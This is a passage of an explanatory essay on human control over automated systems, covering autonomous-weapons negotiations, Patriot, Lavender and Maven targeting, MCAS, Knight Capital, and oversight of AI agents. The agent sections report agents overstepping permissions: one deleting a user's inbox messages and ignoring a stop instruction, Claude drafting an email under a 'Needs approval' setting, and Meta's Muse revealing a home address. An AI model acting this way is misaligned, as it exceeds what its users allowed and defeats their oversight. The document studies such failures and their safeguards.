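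Ireland proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout an operation. Singapore objected that this is not always possible, because an air defence system may have only seconds to respond. Norway, which supported wording like Ireland's, answered that it wanted people to be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law required them to make one, and that this did not mean constant direct control. The two positions are more similar than they seem, but they still differ on cases where circumstances change while a weapon is out of reach of any signal.

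The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL, took a middle position. It agreed that the law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but said they must control its effects in each attack. It also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house or school becomes a military target only if someone uses it for a military purpose, and that use can change from one day to the next.

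| Wording | Where it comes from | Is a careful decision before launch enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" over individual attacks | Article 36, 2013 | Only if the commander knows enough about that particular attack |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | US Directive 3000.09 | It can be, depending on the weapon and the situation |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Geneva draft, December 2025 | Not by itself, because people should also limit the weapon and be able to deactivate it or have it disable itself |
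| "Control and human judgment" | Geneva report, September 2026 | States disagree |

### What the states agreed, and what they postponed

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with the reversed phrase. When in den Bosch presented it to a committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, he called it a "monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few states had forced fundamental changes and deletions at the last minute. One deleted paragraph dealt with manufacturing. According to a United Nations transcript from earlier that week, in den Bosch said he had removed it because states could not agree on how binding its wording should be.

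The states also disagree about what their agreement requires. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Before the adoption, Turkey stated that the phrase "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. A state that holds both views could endorse the phrase without changing its practices.

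Human Rights Watch argued in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report on the UN talks was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it did not fully reflect the progress made. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), an earlier draft had already captured much of the substance of the talks.

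The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

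Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Serious drafting can now begin, which is some progress. But states that want no treaty have little reason to make concessions on the text while they can still veto its legal form.

### Is the standard too vague, or a ban in disguise?

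One objection to "meaningful human control" is that the term is too vague to guide anyone, because it leaves open who must have control, over what, and how much. The Geneva phrase has the same problem. In 2025 the chair was still asking delegates whether "context-appropriate" control could take place entirely before a weapon selected its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

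Legal standards are often vague at first. Courts and armies have applied words like "excessive" and "feasible" in IHL for decades without numerical thresholds, because cases, manuals and training give those words meaning. Roff and Moyes defended "meaningful" partly for this reason, as a general principle whose details states would have to work out. Nobody has yet agreed on those details, which weakens the defence. The limits on targets, area and time in the chair's text would supply some of them, but Israel wanted the list introduced as measures that states could use "where appropriate".

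The other objection to requiring "meaningful human control" is that it would in effect ban autonomous weapons without saying so. If control means that a person approves every shot, no weapon that selects its own targets could meet the standard, and neither could many air defences already in service. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, noted that the standard might also be stricter than any applied to older weapons. A Second World War bomber crew, for example, chose when to release its bombs but had little control over where they fell.

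This objection works against a strict version of the standard, but less well against the version that the ICRC and Norway defended, which explicitly does not require constant direct control. That version would still rule out weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, but Article 36 was always open about wanting to prohibit weapons that lacked meaningful human control.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari quotes the agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An earlier draft required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Sari argues that without those words, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of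 an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed information to one. Apart from that possibility, the definition would exclude a system that only recommends targets to officers, even if they approve its recommendations carelessly.

### Patriot: two kinds of human control, the same result

The American Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

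On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. According to a summary of the inquiry published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004, the computer's criteria for such missiles were far too broad. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder for the crew to check with anyone else.

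The crew made the decision to fire, but their main source of information was the computer that had misidentified the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, another battery shot down an American Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* that the system displayed an incoming missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring their launchers to "ready", apparently as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers became available. The crew could have prevented this, but they did not realise that readying the launchers would cause the battery to fire.

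In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, both incidents failed on tracking. The crews wanted to destroy enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but the computer responded to patterns of speed and direction that missiles and aircraft could share. It is less clear whether the incidents also failed on tracing. The engineers could presumably have understood the fault, but John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the army's response, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crews' training had left them trusting the automation uncritically.

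The problem was worse because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. A panel of the US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the period, while Patriots had engaged only nine enemy missiles. With some 60 batteries deployed, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, three million observations would produce three false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that fired at everything labelled "missile" would then be wrong one time in four.

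The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The combination is important because a connection to another radar might have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado, while an extra control alone would not have.

### Lavender: twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for a report in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender. They said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

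The officers said that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender about 90% accurate. The army then allowed officers to treat Lavender's lists almost like orders, without examining the underlying data. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. He said he added no value beyond being a "stamp of approval".

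If these figures are right, officers could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and some 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Checking that each target was male would have caught very few of these errors. The armed groups had no women, so officers who heard a female voice knew there was a mistake, but a male police officer or a man with the same nickname as a militant would have passed the check. More time would have helped only if the officers had also looked at different evidence.

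The officers said that after a name was approved, another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when the targeted man entered his family home. Sometimes hours passed before the strike, and nobody checked whether he was still there. They also said that, at some stages, the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People set that limit, so a machine that followed its commanders' intentions perfectly would have applied it.

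The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said army rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. An army can require an independent examination while its officers, under pressure to produce targets, spend 20 seconds on it. But the accounts of what the software did cannot both be right, because a database that only cross-references records does not assign people a likelihood of being militants. The officers' stories are hard to dismiss because they are consistent with one another and contain specific numbers, but the officers are anonymous. As in the Cigna case, records of how long each approval took and what was on the screen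 would be better evidence than either side's description.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video for objects of interest. Palantir, a data analysis company, later built it into a system that combines satellite images and other intelligence on one screen, flags possible targets, and helps staff match them to weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, found that about 20 people using Maven could roughly match a targeting team of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, which would leave 72 seconds per decision if 20 people split the work evenly.

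Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of about one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before.

On the war's first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, at least 123 of them children, and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

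Bloomberg gives the most detailed account of the cause, based on interviews with officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. They blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, repeats these findings, but the headline overstates them because AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon had published nothing. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been delayed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

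Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company could be right in a narrow sense, since Maven may have worked as designed if someone gave it an old record that listed the site as military. But a targeting system that people use at this speed also needs a way to detect outdated information. Whether Palantir or the military was responsible for that depends on facts that are not public.

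David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, an officer who saw the same old images as the software would have had no reason to object. To catch the error, someone needed independent and more recent information, such as a new photograph, and enough time to look at it. The reported staffing cuts included the office responsible for protecting civilians, whose staff might have asked for both. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

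US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Software can compare thousands of target records with recent images, a job for which there may be too few analysts. This check would not help if the second program relied on the same outdated images as the first.

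### Who sets the standard?

While states argued in Geneva, Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

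Each side has a reasonable concern. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, so it would be odd if a private company decided how a democracy may fight. But Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon interpret "appropriate", and a developer may know better than its customer when a model is likely to fail. Refusing to sell a product for a job it cannot do safely is ordinary practice in other industries.

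The courts have not decided which standard of human control is right. In September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional because it punished the company for its speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

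Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to the Minab strike. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. A ban on fully autonomous weapons, whether in a contract or a treaty, does not cover a system that recommends a school as a target if an officer then approves the strike.

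## What can be done when a machine acts too fast or too often for human review?

When nobody can review a machine's decisions as it makes them, people can still set limits in advance, stop the machine once it goes wrong, and undo or correct what it has done. Aircraft makers and financial regulators have relied on these methods for years. The methods work worst against irreversible harms that nobody thought to forbid. As of late 2026, ordinary users of AI agents have the same difficulty reviewing decisions, because an agent can take far more actions in an hour than a person can read.

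### MCAS: pilots against a repeating command

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which make the nose tend to rise when the aircraft is already meeting the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail without the pilots' approval. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS pushed two airliners into dives, killing all 346 people on board.

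On the first of them, Lion Air Flight 610, the sequence was as follows:

1. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the airflow, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. That sensor read about 21 degrees too high.
2. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, the false reading triggered MCAS, which could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.
3. The captain pressed the trim switches on his control column, which stopped MCAS and moved the tail back.
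4. Five seconds after he let go, the false reading triggered MCAS again.

This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

The pilots could end the cycle with two switches near the throttles, which cut power to the motor that moves the tail. A pilot can then move the tail with a hand wheel. Another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the day before, used those switches and landed safely. But the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. The false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crew of Flight 610 had to find the cause among several alarms. Pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not interrupt MCAS.

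Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. At about 0.27 degrees a second, the tail moves 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten. The US National Transportation Safety Board had also found that Boeing tested pilots' responses to the tail movement without the alarms that a faulty sensor would also cause.

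The Lion Air crew could have stopped MCAS but did not know enough to do so. Before the second crash, Boeing had described the problem to airlines, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew to use the cut-out switches. But within minutes they were flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn by hand. They apparently switched the power back on to use the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

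Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once, rather than repeatedly, when the angle becomes too steep, and its movement of the tail is limited so that pilots can counter it by pulling back on the column. Pilots must also train for such faults in a simulator. They still don't approve each activation beforehand, but they no longer lose control of the aircraft if they react slowly. Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree is safe only because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

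### Collision avoidance that does not ask

Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over from the pilot more abruptly than MCAS did. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control.

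A system that automatically pulls an aircraft out of a dive cannot depend on the pilot's approval, because many of the pilots it is meant to save are disoriented or unconscious. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona blacked out during a hard turn and dived towards the ground while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up. By the early 2020s, its developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

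People influence this system mostly in advance. The engineers gave it three goals in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, which keeps it from interfering with deliberate low flying. Pilots know it is there and can override it or switch it off.

The two systems also differ in the effects of acting by mistake. An unnecessary pull-up usually takes a fighter away from danger, although it could spoil an attack or bring the fighter close to another aircraft. An unnecessary push of the nose towards the ground just after take-off leaves the pilots very little time. The record of saves leaves out any harm from false activations, but it is good evidence that people would have died if the system had required a human decision in the last second.

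### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a working limit

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, and on the eighth server the setting still switched it on. Power Peg bought or sold shares to fill a customer's order. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded, so Power Peg did not stop when the order was full.

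While processing 212 customer orders, the firm's system made about 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. No person could have approved each one, and many would have looked normal on their own.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the trouble began, staff had the authority to intervene but did not know the cause. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse by switching on Power Peg there too.

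A preset limit would have worked without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which had grown by an average of almost $150 million a minute. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

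The SEC fined Knight $12 million under its 2010 Market Access Rule. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. EU rules that have applied since January 2018 explicitly require a kill function that lets a trading firm cancel all its outstanding orders at once. They also require software that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Under these rules, people set limits on what a program may do, and the program can trade within them without approval for each order.

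A limit has to block an order rather than just warn about it, because people often dismiss warnings. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest produced a pop-up listing 711 warnings, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling through the list. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

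### How many of an agent's actions can one person review?

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which noticed that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication. The agent prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. A user can check an occasional request like this with little effort.

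But suppose a developer runs several agents that together take 2,000 actions an hour, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages, and that she needs 10 seconds to review each one:

actions she can review in an hour = 3,600 seconds ÷ 10 seconds = 360

share of all actions = 360 ÷ 2,000 = 18%

Reviewing every action would take 20,000 seconds of work each hour, enough to occupy nearly six people full-time. A single reviewer would have 1.8 seconds per action, not much more than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial.

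Ten seconds is a realistic time for a quick look. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions took 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per action.

This group also approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, which made up seven of the 18. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. The action they approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed and many probably welcomed. But even without the call, they approved 32% of the unrequested actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

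The developer will therefore stop fewer than 18% of her agents' errors. If she picks actions to review at random and notices half the errors in them, she will stop 9%.

### How closely people look before they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that people approve without looking. To test whether they do, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

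Anthropic compared the testers with a separate classifier that automatically blocks actions it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

These results favour a feature that Anthropic was promoting, and the testers were not working on their own code, so mistakes mattered less to them than to ordinary users. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks.

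People looked more closely when they had something larger to judge. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole task. They may have done so for reasons of taste as well as safety, but they evidently read the plans.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. In the same survey, 69% of the developers agreed that line-by-line code review could not keep up.

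Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The survey data do not show why, and all the answers are people's own estimates of their habits.

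In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click on something every few seconds cancelled out the time the agent was supposed to save.

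Many users respond by moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they tend to step in when something seems unusual. They may be saving their attention for when it is needed, but the figures do not include problems that nobody noticed.

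### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. In the short term, people stop paying attention to what they approve after many similar requests (approval fatigue). Over a longer period, they do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill needed to spot a mistake, as Bainbridge predicted for industrial automation in 1983. A beginner who starts with an agent may never acquire that skill.

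They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions, so a tired user's quick approval can count as evidence that the agent did well. Over time, training may favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans that are easy to approve, which would make later users' reviews even weaker.

There is good evidence for fatigue, shown clearly by the decline from 17% to 5% within a session in Anthropic's test. The evidence for lost skill is more indirect, and much of it comes from other kinds of automation, from people writing essays with a language model, and from developers' descriptions of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but do not show that it has happened.

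Mitchell and colleagues question the argument that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and needs the user to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations and logs would be enough, because a tired person will not read them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. Developers could define what an agent may do without asking, and let it finish a unit of work before presenting all the changes together. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the task without AI. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Neely suggested for medicine, and send those who miss them for a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace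 surveillance that an employer could misuse.

The advice to separate the reviewer from the person who benefits from the output is sensible for a bank or a hospital, but it is of little use to someone whose agent books their holiday, because the user is also the reviewer.

### What agents still ask about in late 2026

Companies have begun to replace routine human approval with automated checks. Anthropic made its check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. The check lets safe actions go ahead without the user's approval and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

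Companies still ask for confirmation mainly for purchases, messages and deletions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that Dots need a Face ID check for each purchase. When a Dot looks for ways to help in the background, it uses read-only tools. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, deleting a file, changing security settings and sharing sensitive information among the actions that may need extra review. Agents that companies set up for their staff need human approval by default for any action that can write data, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, but the person who builds the agent can change this.

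Other companies require approval at different points. Mistral's agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to the French company's *Safety and approvals*. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, Grok Bot sends an email the user has requested as soon as an automated review allows it, and the user sees it first only if the review refers it to them. Users can also click "Always allow" to save a permanent rule for similar actions. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A tired user who clicks "Always allow" once can remove every later request to approve similar actions.

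The settings do not always work as users might expect. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. With its permission set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT asked for approval before using a connected Gmail account, but its separate agent mode opened Gmail through a remote browser, where users could not set permissions. These products change quickly, so the gaps may have closed. The ChatGPT example shows that a permission setting gives little protection if the agent can reach the same account another way.

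### Limits, stop controls, reversibility and sampling

More than half of the answers that Wu and colleagues received about what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Which of these helps depends on the error. Suppose the agents that take 2,000 actions an hour can go wrong in three ways:

| | Buying the same $20 item repeatedly | Emailing a confidential file to the wrong person | Entering 1% of records wrongly |
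|---|---|---|---|
| Preset limit | A $200 daily cap allows ten purchases | Helps only if a rule covers that file or recipient | Does not help |
| Stop control | Prevents further purchases once someone notices | Comes too late | Prevents further errors once someone notices |
| Reversibility | The user may be able to return the items | Nobody can make the recipient forget | The user can restore the records from a backup |
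| Random sampling afterwards | Slower than the cap | Will probably miss it | Finds the problem quickly |

Limits work best when people can count the harm or name it in advance. People also have to commit to the limits. One group in Yan's study set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. This group blocked less than the people who had set no rules and decided on each action one at a time. Yan's result is evidence against asking people to write such rules and then consulting them anyway, but not against firm limits.

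A stop control works only if someone notices the problem and the software enforces the command. An agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour will take about 17 more in the 30 seconds a user might need to react. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox, even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text for the model to interpret, whereas a control outside the model can cut off its access to the account. Automatic triggers work without anyone watching. Examples include the EU's limit on repeated trades and Claude Code's return to manual approval after three blocked actions.

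People have more time to review a machine's actions when those actions can be reversed. Developers use version control, which stores earlier states of the code, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relied on it and on backups to recover from mistakes. An email program can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, although the delay helps only if someone looks at them. Some harms, however, cannot be undone. Michael and Roesner cite a report in *The Guardian* that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, and that a buyer then went to the house.

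Checking a random sample does not take more work as the number of actions grows. If 1% of actions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, whether the agents took 10,000 actions or a million. At 10 seconds each, checking the sample takes 50 minutes, though a reviewer who misses half of the errors would need a sample about twice as large for the same chance of catching one. A sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including a disaster that occurs once in 100,000 actions. Sampling also requires a record of what the agents did, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions.

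None of the four methods deals well with the misdirected email, which does all its damage in one action the agent has permission to take. A person still has to approve such actions beforehand, and the agent has to wait. This is feasible if there are few of them. If 20 of the 2,000 actions in an hour are serious and irreversible, the developer can spend two minutes on each and still have 20 minutes left to check a sample of the others.

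But someone or something has to pick out those 20, and if an action is wrongly left out, the developer never sees it. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by their consequences. When the rule was to block a category, the model let through 14% of the tools that belonged in it. Anthropic says its own automated check does not eliminate risk, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

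## Which decisions do governments let a machine take alone?

Governments differ on which decisions a machine may take alone. Germany generally allows it only where the law leaves officials no choice. France does not let software that rewrites its own rules decide alone. Canada scores each system for risk and requires a human to make the decision above a certain score. The United States sets extra requirements for AI that strongly influences serious decisions, whether or not a person signs off on those decisions. Australia still has no general rule, three years after the royal commission on Robodebt.

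### Germany: where the official has no choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets a machine issue a binding decision in an individual case entirely by itself, but only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", according to the text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. Ludwigs and Velling explain that a law modernising tax procedure introduced the section, which has been in force since January 2017.

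An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do once the facts are settled, such as whether to fine someone. It has a margin of assessment when it judges for itself whether a condition is met and courts only partly review that judgment, as when it grades an oral exam. When the law gives officials a choice, they are expected to consider whether the case differs from others, and a program with one fixed answer makes no such choice. The requirement of a legal provision is also meant to keep an office from automating its decisions merely to save money.

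Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional public broadcasters issue fully automated notices about the fee that funds them, but only where the decision involves no discretion.

Birner's *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* examines section 35a alongside the parallel rules for tax and social security. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, a tax office may assess a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle it, such as an explanation the taxpayer has written in the box provided.

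Tax offices also use software to select returns for human checking. The tax code requires officials to examine the returns that the software flags and a sufficient random sample of returns, since the software's filters may miss errors that nobody anticipated. Officials can also choose any other return to examine, and the authorities must regularly test whether the selection works. The authorities keep the details of the filters secret where publishing them could help people evade tax, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the filters pick the right returns.

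One weakness of the discretion test is that it covers only the legal rule, not the program or its data. Even if refusing housing benefit involves no discretion, the program can wrongly count a one-off back payment as regular income. The Administrative Procedure Act partly addresses this by requiring authorities to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. An office can comply only if it has a way to notice what the tenant wrote.

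A rival view in German legal scholarship is that a machine may also make discretionary decisions, except where special circumstances of the individual case might matter. This is sensible for routine choices that an office always makes in the same way. But somebody has to recognise the special cases, and a tenant who applied late because her child was in hospital may look like any other late applicant until a person reads her letter.

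### France: officials must master the system

In 2018, the French Parliament allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, partly because self-learning software might apply rules that no authority had set. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law but relied on several safeguards:

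- The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and explain the main features on request. If it cannot do this without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions.

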